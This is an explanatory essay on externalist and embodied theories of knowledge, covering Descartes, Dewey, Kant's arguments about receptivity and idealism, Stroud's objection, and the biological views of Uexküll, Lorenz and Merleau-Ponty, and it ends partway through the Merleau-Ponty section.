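# Externalist and Embodied Cognition: Knowers Inside the World and the Idea of a God's-Eye View

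## Detached observers and knowers inside the world

Externalist and embodied accounts of cognition are a family of views in philosophy and cognitive science. They hold that anyone who knows something about the world is also part of it. Such an *embedded knower* has a body and a particular location, and finds things out by moving among them, handling them and feeling their effects. These views developed in opposition to the older idea of a *detached observer*, an imagined knower who registers the world without being part of it or affecting it.

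Hardly anyone now defends the detached observer as a description of how people learn things, but there is still disagreement about what follows from rejecting it. Perhaps bodies and surroundings only explain how people come to know facts that are themselves impersonal. Or perhaps a knower inside the world can know only part of it, or can know it only from a particular perspective.

### Descartes's thinker and Dewey's spectator

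The detached observer, the older of the two figures, owes a good deal to René Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). Descartes wants to find something beyond all doubt, so he withdraws his assent from whatever he can doubt. Towers that look round from far off turn out to be square, and he can find no sure mark to tell dreams from waking life. Two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep, but a sufficiently powerful deceiver could make him go wrong every time he adds. He therefore supposes that a malicious demon produces all outer appearances, and he thinks of himself as having no hands, eyes or senses. He still cannot doubt that he exists, because nobody can deceive a thinker who does not exist. "I am, I exist" is therefore true whenever he thinks it, and as far as he can yet tell, he is a thing that thinks.

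On this view, a mind could have all its thoughts even if the outer world were missing. Descartes did not believe that the world was missing, and the sixth Meditation restores much of the mind's connection to it. He argues that God is not a deceiver and has given us a strong tendency to believe that our sensations come from bodies, so bodies exist. He also argues that the mind is joined to its body more closely than a sailor is to a ship, since a sailor finds damage to the hull by looking, whereas an injured person feels pain.

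Descartes keeps a division of labour between the senses and the mind. The senses show the compound of mind and body what is good or bad for it, but the mind alone judges the truth about external things. A star, for example, makes no bigger an impression on the eye than a candle flame does, and only the understanding can work out which is larger. Proponents of embodied cognition object to this division more than to the evil demon hypothesis.

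In *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), the American philosopher John Dewey gave the older idea of the knower as a detached observer its usual name, the "spectator theory of knowledge". The opening chapter, *Escape from Peril*, traces the theory to a wish for safety. Action is risky because circumstances never repeat exactly and outcomes depend on things nobody controls, while pure thought seemed to offer certainty. But certainty needs an object that stays fixed, so philosophers came to hold that knowing makes no difference to the thing known. They modelled knowing on what they took seeing to be, a process in which light from the object changes the eye but not the object.

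Dewey aimed this charge at nearly all philosophers. Some base knowledge on sense impressions and others on the activity of the intellect, and they disagree about whether the known object is independent of mind. But Dewey says they all exclude practical action from the making of the known object. Kulp's *John Dewey and the Spectator Theory of Knowledge* (1986), like many other commentaries, treats this as his central charge against traditional theories of knowledge.

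Dewey's own knower is a "participator inside the natural and social scene", as he puts it in a later chapter, *The Naturalization of Intelligence*. The idea had a biological source. Dewey met evolutionary theory as a student, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *John Dewey*, it turned him towards the interaction between organism and environment. By 1929 he also had physics to point to. Werner Heisenberg had shown that fixing a particle's velocity leaves its position indeterminate within a certain range, and the other way round. Dewey explains this by the act of observing: to make an electron visible at least one "bullet" of light must hit it, and the same observation cannot measure the shove. (Physicists now derive the uncertainty relation from the quantum state itself, without appeal to a shove, so the illustration supports Dewey less well than he thought.)

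From this he argues that if the object of knowledge is the thing as it was before anyone looked, then looking changes it and knowing defeats its own purpose. He avoids this problem by holding that the object of knowledge consists in the results of deliberately conducted operations, not the untouched thing. In his view, philosophers who reason that we know only appearances because the mind intervenes in knowing have noticed that the spectator is a fiction but still use the spectator's standard.

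### A thermometer in warm water

A small piece of school physics helps to show how much of this holds up. Take a thermometer with the same heat capacity as 5 g of water, starting at 20 °C, and put it into 100 g of water at 60 °C. Ignore the cup and the air. Heat flows until the two agree on a temperature *T*, and the heat that the water loses is the heat that the thermometer gains:

100 × (60 − *T*) = 5 × (*T* − 20), so *T* = (100 × 60 + 5 × 20) / 105 = 58.1 °C.

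The thermometer has cooled the water while measuring it. Physics students learn about this effect early, and *Heat Capacity*, a University of Toronto laboratory guide, includes a correction for the thermometer. Someone who knows that the thermometer started at 20 °C can use the equation to calculate that the water started at 60 °C. Someone who knows only that the thermometer started between 10 and 30 °C can conclude only that the water started between 59.5 and 60.5 °C.

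Four claims about knowledge, which writers on the subject often run together, come apart here.

- The *interaction claim* holds that knowers gain knowledge of objects only through causal exchange with them. A thermometer that exchanges no heat with the water registers nothing about it. (An infrared thermometer held above the cup is no exception, since it absorbs radiation from the water.)
- The *constitution claim* holds that body or environment is a part of knowing, not only a cause of it. Suppose that someone reads the scale and does the correction in pencil. On this claim the glass tube or the pencilled sum may belong to the thinking itself. Its opponents say that they merely supply a process that goes on in the head.
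- The *perspective claim* holds that what a knower knows, and not only how the knower learns it, reflects the knower's standpoint. The figure 58.1 reflects the thermometer's history as well as the water's. Had the same instrument started at 80 °C, it would have read 61.0.
- The *limit claim* holds that no knower can have complete or standpoint-free knowledge of the world. The person with the one-degree band cannot narrow it by staring harder at the scale.

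The large question in this field is whether accepting the interaction claim or the constitution claim commits someone to the other two. In the cup of water, at least, interaction alone does not produce a limit. Every reading disturbs the water, yet one person recovers its exact starting temperature. The other is left with a band of possible temperatures because they have one equation and two unknowns, the starting temperatures of the water and the thermometer. Reading the thermometer before dipping it would remove the band, since a thermometer left on the table shows its own temperature. A thermometer with a tenth of the heat capacity would shrink the band to a tenth of a degree. Getting from interaction to a real limit therefore requires a further premise, such as that some facts about a knower's own condition stay out of that knower's reach whatever they do, or that no one can make the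 disturbance as small as they like. Either could be true of physical observers in general, but it needs its own argument.

The cup is also a problem for Dewey's dilemma, because the measurement alters the water and yet, with the correction, gives the temperature the water had before. Dewey anticipated this reply. He says that calculating the displacement gives only a theoretical result, which a further observation would have to confirm, and that observation has effects of its own. He is partly right, since the 5 g figure does depend on other measurements, and those on others. But this shows only that "60" is an inference and might be wrong, not that the inference is about something other than the water as it was. Dewey has a good case here against certainty, but a much weaker one against knowledge of things as they were before anyone touched them.

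The perspective claim is harder to refute. The correction removes the effect of the thermometer's starting temperature, but it leaves in place the Celsius scale, which anyone can convert, and the concept of temperature, which is harder to set aside. Immanuel Kant argued that we know objects only by being affected by them, and that our own forms of sensing and thinking shape everything we know in this way. The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that science could work towards an *absolute conception*, a description that depends as little as possible on the describer's peculiarities, and the thermometer example cannot settle whether he was right.

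The constitution claim is somewhat separate from the question of detached observers, because counting the pencil as part of somebody's thinking makes no difference to how hot the water was.

### What "externalism" means

The word has three established uses, and Carter, Kallestrup and colleagues (2014), in *Varieties of Externalism*, separate them with some care.

*Content externalism* is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Externalism About Mental Content* states that to have certain beliefs, a person must be related to the environment in the right way. Two people with identical brains could then have different beliefs because their rivers contain different substances. The view does not imply that thinking happens outside the head, but it does conflict with Descartes's supposition that all his thoughts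 could stay the same if the world did not exist.

*Active externalism*, or the extended mind, holds that things outside the body can be working parts of a thinker's mental processes. It therefore concerns the vehicles of thought, the physical things and processes that carry out thinking.

*Epistemic externalism* is the view that a belief can be knowledge because of facts, such as its reliability, that the believer need not be aware of. Suppose a cook trusts a kitchen thermometer that happens to be accurate, without ever having wondered whether it is. Many epistemic externalists would grant that the cook knows how hot the oil is. Epistemic internalists typically require reasons that the cook could find by reflection, and they have a good case too. Suppose a demon deceives one of two people whose experiences are indistinguishable. Internalists say that both are equally justified in what they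 believe, although only one of them forms beliefs reliably.

Accepting one of these positions does not obviously commit someone to the others. The philosopher Laurence BonJour argued that content externalism leads to epistemic externalism. If a person's surroundings partly determine the content of a belief, reflection cannot reveal all of that content, and so cannot reveal how the belief supports other beliefs. James Chase replied with the case of the demon's victim. Internalists already count the victim as justified, so the support that matters to them must hold between aspects of belief that the victim shares with everyone else, and reflection can reveal those aspects. Carter and colleagues describe the exchange and note that Chase's reply, if sound, removes only the most direct connection between the two views.

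The American philosopher Hilary Putnam uses the word "externalist" in two nearly opposite senses. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" he argued for an externalist account of linguistic meaning, which others then extended to the mind, as *Externalism and the First-Person Perspective* recounts. His *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) again relies on an externalist account to argue that the sceptic's fantasy of being a brain in a vat refutes itself, according to *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But Putnam also applies the label to the position he attacks, *metaphysical realism*, on which the world is a fixed totality of mind-independent objects with one true and complete description. *Putnam and Physical Realism* quotes his reason for calling this perspective externalist, which is that "its favorite point of view is a God's Eye point of view".

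A *God's-eye view* is a standpoint outside all human concepts and interests, from which someone could give the one true description of the world. Putnam defended externalism about meaning, which places the thinker inside the world, but rejected the "externalist perspective", which places the describer outside it. He called his own alternative "internal realism". Readers who assume that "externalism" and "externalist" refer to the same view here will mistake his position for the one he rejected.

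### The four E's

Since the mid-2000s philosophers and cognitive scientists have grouped several of these views under the label "4E cognition".

- *Embodied* cognition is the view that parts of the body beyond the brain help to make up, or at least shape, mental processes.
- *Embedded* cognition is the view that thinkers lean on their surroundings to get mental work done, while the surroundings themselves stay outside the mind.
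- *Extended* cognition is the view that the surroundings can be part of the mental process, as with Otto, the Alzheimer's patient in a well-known thought experiment whose notebook does the work of memory.
- *Enactive* cognition, or enactivism, is the view that cognition is a living body's activity, through which a creature brings forth a meaningful world instead of copying a ready-made one.

The most important distinction here is between causing cognition and constituting it. Embedded cognition claims only causal dependence, which someone who thinks all cognition happens in the brain can accept fairly easily. Extended cognition claims that things outside the body can be part of cognition. Embodied cognition can make either a causal or a constitutive claim about the body, and writers do not always say which. Carter and colleagues think the constitutive version is hard to limit to the body.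 If heavy interdependence between brain and body makes the body part of the mind, they see no principled reason to exclude a tool on which the brain depends just as heavily. Enactivists have the most to say about perspective, since a world that a creature brings forth is presumably in some sense that creature's world.

The four views fit together less neatly than their label suggests. Embodied theorists tend to think that the particular body matters, whereas in the usual argument for extended minds, only the job something does matters, regardless of what it is made of or where it is.

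### Detachment and neutrality

People who call knowledge "objective" may mean that it comes from no standpoint (*detachment*) or that nobody's values have influenced it (*neutrality*). One is possible without the other. A thermometer is neutral because it has no values, but it is not detached, because it sits in the water it measures and its own starting temperature changes the water's temperature.

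Dewey gives the best example of a knower who stands apart from the world but is not impartial about it. In *Philosophy's Search for the Immutable*, the second chapter of *The Quest for Certainty*, he describes a tradition that ranked desire and practical activity far below pure reason, because it saw desire as a sign of lacking something. The same tradition then gave pure reason the job of proving that ultimate reality contains the values people most desire. Dewey found this ironic and also harmful, because proving that the good is eternally safe somewhere else does nothing to make it safer here and uses up effort that could have gone into doing so.

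An argument against the detached observer does not by itself show that values colour every finding. A nurse stands in a particular place when she takes a patient's temperature, and she takes it because she wants the patient to live. If anything, that wish gives her a reason to read the scale carefully.

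## Kant's argument that knowledge needs contact with objects

Immanuel Kant gave the interaction claim its classic form. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, heavily revised in 1787), he argued that human beings can know an object only if it acts on them. He also held the much more contentious view that we know things only as they appear to us, never as they are in themselves. Readers often treat the two claims as one, as if needing contact with objects already prevented us from knowing them as they are. But Kant relied on his theory of space and time to get from the first claim to the second. It matters a good deal for the embedded knower whether the second follows without that theory.

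### Receptivity

For Kant, knowing involves two capacities. Through *sensibility*, which he also describes as *receptivity*, we receive impressions from the things that affect us, and through *understanding* we bring what we receive under concepts. Someone looking at an oak in a garden has an *intuition* of it, a direct awareness of one particular thing, while the concept "tree" covers that oak and every other tree. Kant argues that even thought far removed from the senses must eventually relate back to intuition, because humans have no other access to objects.

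Kant's opponents here included the German philosophers Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz and Christian Wolff. As Kant read them, the senses supply a blurred version of what the intellect could grasp distinctly, so clearer thinking would bring us closer to things as they really are. He replied that even if our sensory awareness of a body were perfectly clear, we would still be aware only of how the body affects us.

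But receptivity covers only half of the interaction claim. Kant requires the object to act on the knower, but in this part of the book he does not require the knower to act on the object. A thermometer does both, since it can register the water's heat only by taking some of it, but a ghost that could see without affecting anything would also meet Kant's condition. This stage of the argument therefore rules out learning what the world contains by reasoning alone, but it does not rule out a detached observer.

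Kant holds that whatever the senses receive has a matter and a form. The matter is sensation, such as the hardness or colour of a table. To find the form, he starts with the idea of a body and removes everything that the understanding thinks about it, such as substance and force, and then everything that belongs to sensation. Extension and shape remain. He concludes that space is the form in which we order whatever affects us from outside, that time is the form in which we order all our experiences, and that both forms come from us.

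Kant has several reasons for saying this about space. We could not have learned about space by noticing that things lie outside us and beside one another, because noticing this already requires a representation of space. We can think of space with nothing in it, but we cannot represent there being no space. There is also only one space, and particular spaces are parts of it, whereas oaks fall under the concept "tree" without being parts of it, so he classes space as an intuition and not a concept. He also argues from geometry. Two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and Kant thinks this is necessarily so. We cannot learn it by analysing the words "line" and "triangle", and measuring triangles could show only that it has held so far. He thinks we can know it in advance only if space is the form of our own outer sense.

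Kant's geometrical argument is weaker now than when he made it, because physicists since Albert Einstein have treated the geometry of physical space as something to measure, and near a massive body it departs slightly from Euclid's. His other arguments do not depend on this one, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant*, some scholars rest his case mainly on them.

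### The human standpoint and things in themselves

Kant writes that it is "solely from the human standpoint that we can speak of space" (A26/B42, in the standard page numbering of the two editions). Apart from our capacity to be affected by objects, he adds, the representation of space stands for nothing at all. Everything we meet as an outer object is in space, and this holds for every human being, so he does not mean that space is an illusion. The whole species shares this standpoint, unlike one person's view of a scene. The taste of a wine depends on the taster, and a rose may look a different colour to different people, but without space nothing could be an outer object for any of us.

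Kant explains the point with a rainbow. People call the rainbow in a sunny shower a mere appearance and the rain the real thing. Kant accepts this as physics, because the rain is there in the same way for everyone, wherever they stand. But he says that the raindrops, their round shape and even the space they fall through are appearances too. He accepts that scientists can separate what depends on one observer's position from what holds for all human observers. His own claim is about the perspective that all human observers share, which comparing them with one another could not reveal.

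*Things in themselves* are things as they are apart from how they affect us, and Kant says that we know nothing about them. Scholars disagree about what the phrase refers to. On "two-world" readings, appearances are something like mental items, and things in themselves are a separate set of objects behind them. On "one-world" readings, there is a single set of objects, which we can consider either in relation to knowers or apart from them. Some one-world readers, including the philosopher Rae Langton, think the distinction is between two kinds of properties, so that we know how things relate to us and to one another but not their intrinsic nature. Kant does say that outer sense gives us only relations, namely places, changes of place and the forces that govern them. On Langton's reading, a physicist's knowledge of how bodies act is knowledge of real things, though it doesn't include their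 intrinsic nature.

Receptivity is a problem for the two-world reading. Friedrich Heinrich Jacobi, an early critic, asked in 1787 which objects are supposed to affect us. If they are appearances, and appearances are mental items, then our sensations come from other contents of our own minds. If they are things in themselves, then Kant seems to know that they cause our sensations, even though he calls them unknowable. One-world readers can answer more easily, by saying that the oak affects us and that we know it only through its effects.

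Kant compares receptive knowers with God to show what is distinctive about them. Theologians deny that God's awareness of things is spatial or temporal. Kant asks what right they have to do so if space and time are conditions of everything that exists, because then they would be conditions of God's existence too. He instead treats space and time as forms of our intuition, which is *derivative* because the object must already exist and must act on us. God's intuition would be *original*, meaning that it would itself give the object its existence, so God would have nothing to find out from things. Kant offers this comparison as an illustration and not as part of his proof, but it makes Dewey's spectator much less like God than the tradition supposed, since the spectator does not create the stars by looking at them and has to wait for their light.

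An old difficulty with the idea of a human standpoint is how we could know that it is only one standpoint. I can learn that my view of a building is only one view by walking round to the back or asking someone across the street, but nobody can do either with a standpoint that all human beings share and none can leave. Hegel and others after Kant objected that he had drawn a boundary that only someone on the far side could see. Kant does mention that other finite beings might sense in forms other than space and time, but he admits that we cannot judge whether any do. His better answer is that people who reason past the limits of experience end up with contradictions. They can construct a proof that the world had a beginning in time and an equally good proof that it had none, and Kant thinks this will go on until they stop treating the world in space and time as a thing in itself. If he is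 right, we can find the limits of our standpoint from inside it. But this answer is only as strong as the paired proofs, which many critics have found weak.

### The Refutation of Idealism

Early reviewers complained that Kant had reduced the outer world to ideas. The second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787) contains a short reply, the *Refutation of Idealism*, aimed at what Kant calls the problematic idealism of Descartes. Descartes's doubter is certain only of "I am" and has to infer everything outside the mind, which always leaves room for error. Kant thought it a "scandal of philosophy" that nobody could offer such a doubter a proof that things outside the mind exist.

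His reply became the model for what philosophers now call a *transcendental argument*. Such an argument starts from something the sceptic grants, usually a fact about the sceptic's own mind, and is meant to show that what the sceptic doubts is a necessary condition of it. The steps below follow George Dicker's reconstruction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Arguments* (2009) presents in full.

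1. I am aware of my own existence in time, which means that I know that some of my experiences came before others.
2. I can know their order only by reference to something lasting that I perceive.
3. No conscious state of my own can serve as this lasting thing.
4. Time itself cannot serve either, because nobody perceives time as such.
5. The only remaining candidates are lasting objects outside me in space.
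6. Therefore I perceive lasting objects in space.

Kant had trouble with the third step. In the main text he writes that the lasting thing cannot be in me because it is what first lets me determine my existence in time. This hardly explains why nothing in me could be the lasting thing. In the preface to the same edition, at Bxxxix, he asks readers to replace the sentence. In the new version, he reasons that everything I find in myself is a representation, and that representations themselves need something lasting, distinct from them, against which I can determine how they change. If I try to date a headache by recalling that I was thinking "it's noon" when it began, I also need some way of dating that thought, since it was another passing state.

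People rely on outer things to work out the order of their past experiences. Kant's example is the motion of the sun relative to objects on the earth. Someone trying to remember whether a telephone call came before a quarrel may recall that it was still light during the call. The Kant scholar Paul Guyer remarks that memories, unlike sports broadcasts, do not come with the time printed on them. Jonathan Bennett found an exception for very short stretches of time. Anyone who remembers hearing the word "mad", and not "dam", knows from that single memory which sound came first. Dicker accepts this and restricts the argument to experiences that we cannot order in that way.

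If the argument works, Descartes had the order of certainty backwards. His doubter may say "I am" without relying on anything outside himself. But once he says that he doubted the distant towers first and arithmetic later, he relies on the outer world he claims to doubt. Kant allows that any particular perception may be a dream or a delusion, and he says we find out by checking how well it fits with the rest of experience. He adds that dreams rework earlier perceptions of outer things, so we could not always have been dreaming.

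The sceptic has several replies. Bertrand Russell pointed out that, for all I know, I came into existence five minutes ago complete with my memories, and a sceptic who takes this seriously will not grant the first step of Kant's argument. But this reply weakens the Cartesian position, because it leaves a thinker who is sure only of the present moment. The clock objection weakens it less. Imagine a digital display in the corner of my field of vision, flashing the date and time every second. The flashes would be in my mind and none of them would last, yet I could use them to order my whole past. Dicker answers, correctly, that nobody has such a display, but the argument then rests on a contingent fact about human beings, and the philosopher Andrew Chignell objects that Kant wanted more than that.

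Even if every step of Kant's argument is accepted, it may prove less than he promised. O'Connor (2006), in *A Missing Step in Kant's Refutation of Idealism*, argues that Kant shows only that we need some outer objects, not that they correspond to our representations of them. Marshall, in *Kant's (Non-Question-Begging) Refutation of Cartesian Scepticism*, describes the usual dilemma: either Kant assumes the outer world, or his "outer things" are themselves representations, as they were for George Berkeley. Marshall thinks that Kant can escape the dilemma with four unstated assumptions, the first of which is about affection, and remarks that proving a mind-independent world from private certainties alone would take "philosophical magic". That seems right, since Kant can move from inner life to outer objects only because he already holds that finite minds get their material from elsewhere.

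### Stroud's objection

In 1968 the philosopher Barry Stroud raised a general difficulty for transcendental arguments. His immediate target was P. F. Strawson, who had revived them in *Individuals* (1959). Strawson started from the fact that we think of the world as containing objects in a single space and time. To think of it that way, we must be able to recognise an object as the same one we encountered before, which requires criteria of sameness that we can apply. Strawson concluded that objects continue to exist while nobody perceives them. Stroud objected that we might apply our best criteria correctly and still mistake a perfect replacement for yesterday's umbrella. To rule this out, Strawson needs the principle that a claim makes sense only if we can find out whether it is true. But anyone who accepts that principle can use it to refute the sceptic directly, so the rest of the argument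 is unnecessary.

De Sá Pereira (2022), in *Rejecting the Plea for Modesty*, quotes Stroud's view that the most such reasoning could prove is that "we must believe that there are material objects and other minds". Schüz, in *Rehabilitating Transcendental Arguments*, puts the objection in a general form: whenever someone claims that a certain fact is a condition of experience, one can replace the fact with the belief in it. Schüz disputes the consensus that this defeats every ambitious argument, but it works against Kant's Refutation of Idealism. A woman in a lifelong coherent dream would believe there was a sun and could order her memories by it just as well. Kant's remark that dreams rework earlier perceptions helps only if she was once awake.

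Many philosophers accepted the objection and lowered their aims. Stern's *Transcendental Arguments* defines a *modest* transcendental argument as one meant to establish only how things must appear to us or what we must believe about them. Stroud later developed an argument of this sort himself. He says that anyone who thinks of the world as independent of us must think of it as containing lasting things. Nobody could discover both that people believe in lasting things and that the belief is false.

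This middle position may not be stable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anthony Brueckner argues that if we really cannot conceive of people holding such beliefs while all of them are false, we have strong evidence that this is impossible, and Stroud's concession to the sceptic begins to look empty. Mark Sacks makes the opposite objection, that someone who admits an indispensable belief may well be untrue will feel less justified in holding it. De Sá Pereira rejects the retreat altogether and reads the Refutation as proving that something mind-independent underlies my awareness of my own existence in time, though not what that thing is like.

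A more interesting defence concerns where the mind gets its material. In the preface Kant says that things outside us supply "the whole matter for our cognitions, even for our inner sense", and on one reading this is the real argument of the Refutation. Inner sense starts out empty and cannot produce contents of its own, so whatever I find when I look inward came originally through outer sense. Kant would then be an early content externalist, since what my thoughts contain would depend on things outside me that have acted on my senses.

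The comparison is fair up to a point. Kant makes the general claim that a mind that had never been in contact with anything outer would have nothing to think about. The Refutation does not settle the more specific claim of present-day content externalists, that people with identical brains can have different thoughts. The reading also does not fully answer Descartes, because a doubter can agree that the mind does not make its own material and still ask why a demon could not have supplied it. Defenders of the reading concede that it gives good reasons against scepticism but does not conclusively refute it.

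### From contact to ignorance

Kant's argument so far supports the interaction claim well enough. People often credit him with a much shorter argument for the limit claim than the one he gives.

1. We know objects only through their effects on us.
2. Those effects depend partly on our own make-up.
3. We cannot step out of our make-up.
4. Therefore we never know things as they are apart from our make-up.

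The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of reasoning a "short argument to idealism", a term from the Kant scholar Karl Ameriks, because it reaches Kant's conclusion without discussing space and time. Kant himself argued in his *Inaugural Dissertation* of 1770 that objects affect different subjects differently, and that the senses therefore show us things only as they appear. Strawson and Langton, in their different ways, think the *Critique* still relies on this argument, but Ameriks disagrees.

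The Australian philosopher David Stove considered this the worst argument in the world. In the 1980s he held a competition to find the worst argument and awarded the prize to his own entry, which was roughly that we can know things only as they relate to us, or under our own forms of perception and understanding, so we cannot know things as they are in themselves. Stove objected that the premise is a tautology. We can know things only in the ways in which we can know them, but nothing follows from this about what we know. Similarly, we can touch a stone only by touching it with something, but it doesn't follow that we never touch the stone.

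The phrase "apart from our make-up" in the last line is ambiguous. If it describes the knowing, the conclusion is that we cannot know things without using our own faculties. This follows from the premises, but nobody denied it. If it describes the things, the conclusion is that we cannot know any feature that things have whether or not we exist. This claim is startling, and the premises do not support it. A surveyor needs instruments to find a mountain's height, but the mountain had that height before there were any surveyors.

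The second premise, which is not a tautology, could support a better argument. If every effect is a joint product of the object and of us, perhaps we can never tell which part is ours, just as one reading of a thermometer in an unknown state leaves the water's temperature uncertain. This has some force where our contribution is both fixed and unknown, but much of it is neither. We can check one sense against another and compare people whose eyes differ, which is how we know that colour depends on the perceiver. We cannot, however, vary all of our make-up at once.

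Kant's own argument escapes Stove's objection because he denies that things in themselves are in space for a particular reason, that space is the form of our sensibility. Critics since the eighteenth century have asked why space could not be a feature of things as well. Scholars call this the *neglected alternative*, or Trendelenburg's gap, after the nineteenth-century philosopher Adolf Trendelenburg. Similarly, a leaf may be green even though someone who has worn green spectacles all her life cannot learn this by looking.

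Kant gives two arguments against this possibility. The first is that nobody can intuit a thing's property before the thing is there to act on them, so whatever we intuit in advance cannot be a property of things in themselves. The second is about geometry. If a triangle were something in itself, with no relation to you, he asks, how could you claim that what necessarily lies in you must also belong to the triangle? This shows at most that we would have no guarantee of a match. Kant also thought it would be an unlikely coincidence if things happened to fit a form that we bring to them. But it would be no coincidence if our way of sensing had itself developed among spatial things, as later biological versions of Kant's view suppose. Present-day defenders argue that what Kant means by an intuition closes the gap, but that only helps people who accept his theory of intuition.

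A weaker conclusion survives. We cannot compare our whole way of sensing and thinking with things all at once, so we have no proof that everything we take to be a feature of the world really is one. Things may also have features that never make any difference to us, and we will not find out about those. This is a real limit, but a much smaller one than Kant's. It leaves open whether things in themselves are in space, while Kant says they are not, and it gives no reason to doubt any particular finding about the distance of a star.

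### Does Kant's knower have a body?

*Kant on Embodiment*, a thesis from the University of Cambridge, argues that Kant's subject knows the world through bodily activity in it, whereas most readers have taken that subject to be a mind with certain forms built into it. The thesis gives three reasons: we could not apply the structures that unify sense perception without embodied activity, our awareness of ourselves in time depends on such activity among objects in space, and we discover the forces that make up matter only by acting bodily. The third reason draws on Kant's later *Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Science* (1786). It would also supply the missing half of the interaction claim, that the knower acts on objects, because someone who learns about a heavy door by pushing it is acting on the door.

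In the first argument about space in the *Critique*, Kant explains "outside me" as meaning in a different region of space from the one I am in, so the knower evidently has a location. In the second note to the Refutation of Idealism, he says that we can perceive how things stand in time only through motion relative to something that lasts, and that matter is the only lasting thing we have. The bare "I" cannot be that lasting thing, because it has nothing like the impenetrability through which we feel matter.

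Neither passage goes quite as far as the thesis. Something can have a location without having a body, as the viewpoint in a video game does. In the note on matter, Kant requires there to be bodies that I can perceive, without saying that one of them must be mine. The step from there to a bodily knower is short, because I could hardly watch the sun cross the sky without being somewhere under it, but Kant does not take it in that passage.

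The step would also complicate Kant's idealism. *Kant on Embodiment* makes the causally active body a transcendental condition of experience, which is a strong form of the constitution claim. But a body is an object in space, and Kant says that objects in space are appearances, which exist only in relation to beings who sense as we do. On the two-world reading, one appearance would then have to exist before any appearance could. The one-world reading has less difficulty, since it takes my body to be a real thing that I know, like everything else, through the way it affects me.

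## From Kant's fixed mind to living bodies: the enactive view

Kant thought that all human beings bring the same forms of space, time and understanding to their experience, and he gave those forms no history. Later biologists and philosophers kept the idea that knowers contribute something to what they know, but they located this contribution in the body, which differs between species and has a long history. Crippen, in *Pragmatic Evolutions of the Kantian a priori*, finds an early version of this view in the American pragmatists. William James held that a person's interests are the real *a priori* element in cognition, using Kant's term for what we bring to experience rather than get from it. Dewey extended this to the limbs. In Crippen's example, a person can roll a ceramic jar between their palms but not a crate, so the hands and the object together limit which experiences are possible.

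Enactivists take this line of thought furthest. They say that living bodies bring forth the worlds they know. This sounds like the strongest form of the perspective claim, but its strength depends on what they mean by "world".

### The tick's few signals

The Estonian-born biologist Jakob von Uexküll gave later writers their standard example. A female tick, blind and deaf, climbs a twig and waits. She lets go when she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off. If she lands on something warm, she feels her way to a hairless patch and feeds. Hardly anything else in the meadow affects her.

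Uexküll (1934), in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, says that everything an animal perceives makes up its perception world and everything it produces makes up its effect world. Together they form one closed unit, the animal's *Umwelt* (German for "environment"). *Mind After Uexküll* (Feiten, 2020) quotes his view that biology should expand Kant's results by considering the part our own body plays and by studying how other animals relate to objects. Kant had put the three dimensions of space in the mind, but Uexküll put them in the semicircular canals of the inner ear, three loops that work as a coordinate system.

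Uexküll went on to deny that there is one space and time for all living beings. Even a single person lives in several spaces, he says, citing among other evidence an old experiment by Ernst Heinrich Weber. When an experimenter places the points of a compass a little more than a centimetre apart on the nape of someone's neck, the person feels two points. As the experimenter moves them down the back, keeping the same gap, the person feels them draw together until they seem to touch at one place. This shows that touch is coarser on the back than on the neck. It hardly shows that there are two spaces, because the experimenter has to keep the compass at a fixed width, and that width belongs to neither the neck's space nor the back's.

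Uexküll answers that the surroundings from which we cut out the tick's *Umwelt* are only our own human *Umwelt*. He applies this to scientists too. Better instruments bring us closer to things but give us no new sense organs, so even atoms and electrons remain, for him, marks of "our senses and ideas". The words "and ideas" matter, because no human sense registers the molecular structure of butyric acid, yet chemists worked it out. If ideas count as part of the human *Umwelt*, then people can enlarge it by thinking and experimenting, and it no longer resembles the tick's.

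Feiten points out that writers use *Umwelt* in two ways. In the deflated sense, it means the subset of physical features that an animal can detect and act on, which an outsider can list. In the full sense, it means the world that an individual animal constructs and experiences. Feiten argues that only the full sense matches what Uexküll meant, though Uexküll slips into the deflated sense when he calls an *Umwelt* a piece cut out of the surroundings.

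### Lorenz and the horse's hoof

In 1941 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz, then a professor at Kant's old university in Königsberg, argued in *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology* that our *a priori* forms are the working of an organ, the central nervous system, which evolved like any other. A horse's hoof suits the steppe before the horse is born, and a fish's fin suits the water before the fish hatches. Likewise, our forms of perception exist before any individual's experience, as Kant said, but they evolved through our species' long interaction with real things. On this view, they don't prescribe the properties of those things, just as a fin doesn't prescribe the properties of water.

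This supplies a cause for the match between our form of sensing and real space, which Kant had dismissed as an unlikely coincidence.

Lorenz also disputes two of Kant's other conclusions. Kant took the limit of possible experience to be the same for every being that senses as we do. Lorenz says that biologists have to investigate it species by species, and that it would be absurd to define reality in itself by whatever humans cannot currently grasp. Kant also held that even an angel would have to obey our laws of thought, which Lorenz calls presumptuous. He compares our categories to the dots of a newspaper photograph, which form a clear picture at arm's length but not under a magnifying glass. He says that our ordinary notions of space, causality and substance similarly break down in atomic physics.

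The example is also a better way to find our limits from inside than Kant's paired proofs, because Lorenz can point to experiments in which the old categories gave wrong answers and physicists replaced them.

Lorenz's argument is weakest in its step from useful to accurate. A frog that snaps at any small dark moving thing will eat well without knowing what a fly is. Lorenz partly admits this, saying that our forms have "a practical biological sufficiency" but no absolute validity. His argument also relies on biology, which people learned by using the forms whose reliability is in question, so it will not convince a sceptic who wants proof from outside those forms. It does explain how a knower with a local, evolved standpoint could get a good deal right.

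### Merleau-Ponty's body

Lorenz treats the body as zoologists describe it, whereas the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), begins with the body as a person experiences it. I can walk round a table and see its far side, but I cannot walk round my own body, because it is where I look from. Merleau-Ponty calls the body "the vehicle of being in the world" and holds that without it there would be no objects for us.

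Jeuk (2017) gives an illustration in *Constitution Embodiment*, also drawing on Martin Heidegger. A branch on a forest path is sharp because a creature with skin like mine, moving at my speed, will cut itself on it. Among the countless relations between me and the trees, I notice the sharpness because I care about not getting hurt. On this view the body helps to determine what there is to notice, which makes this a version of the constitution claim.

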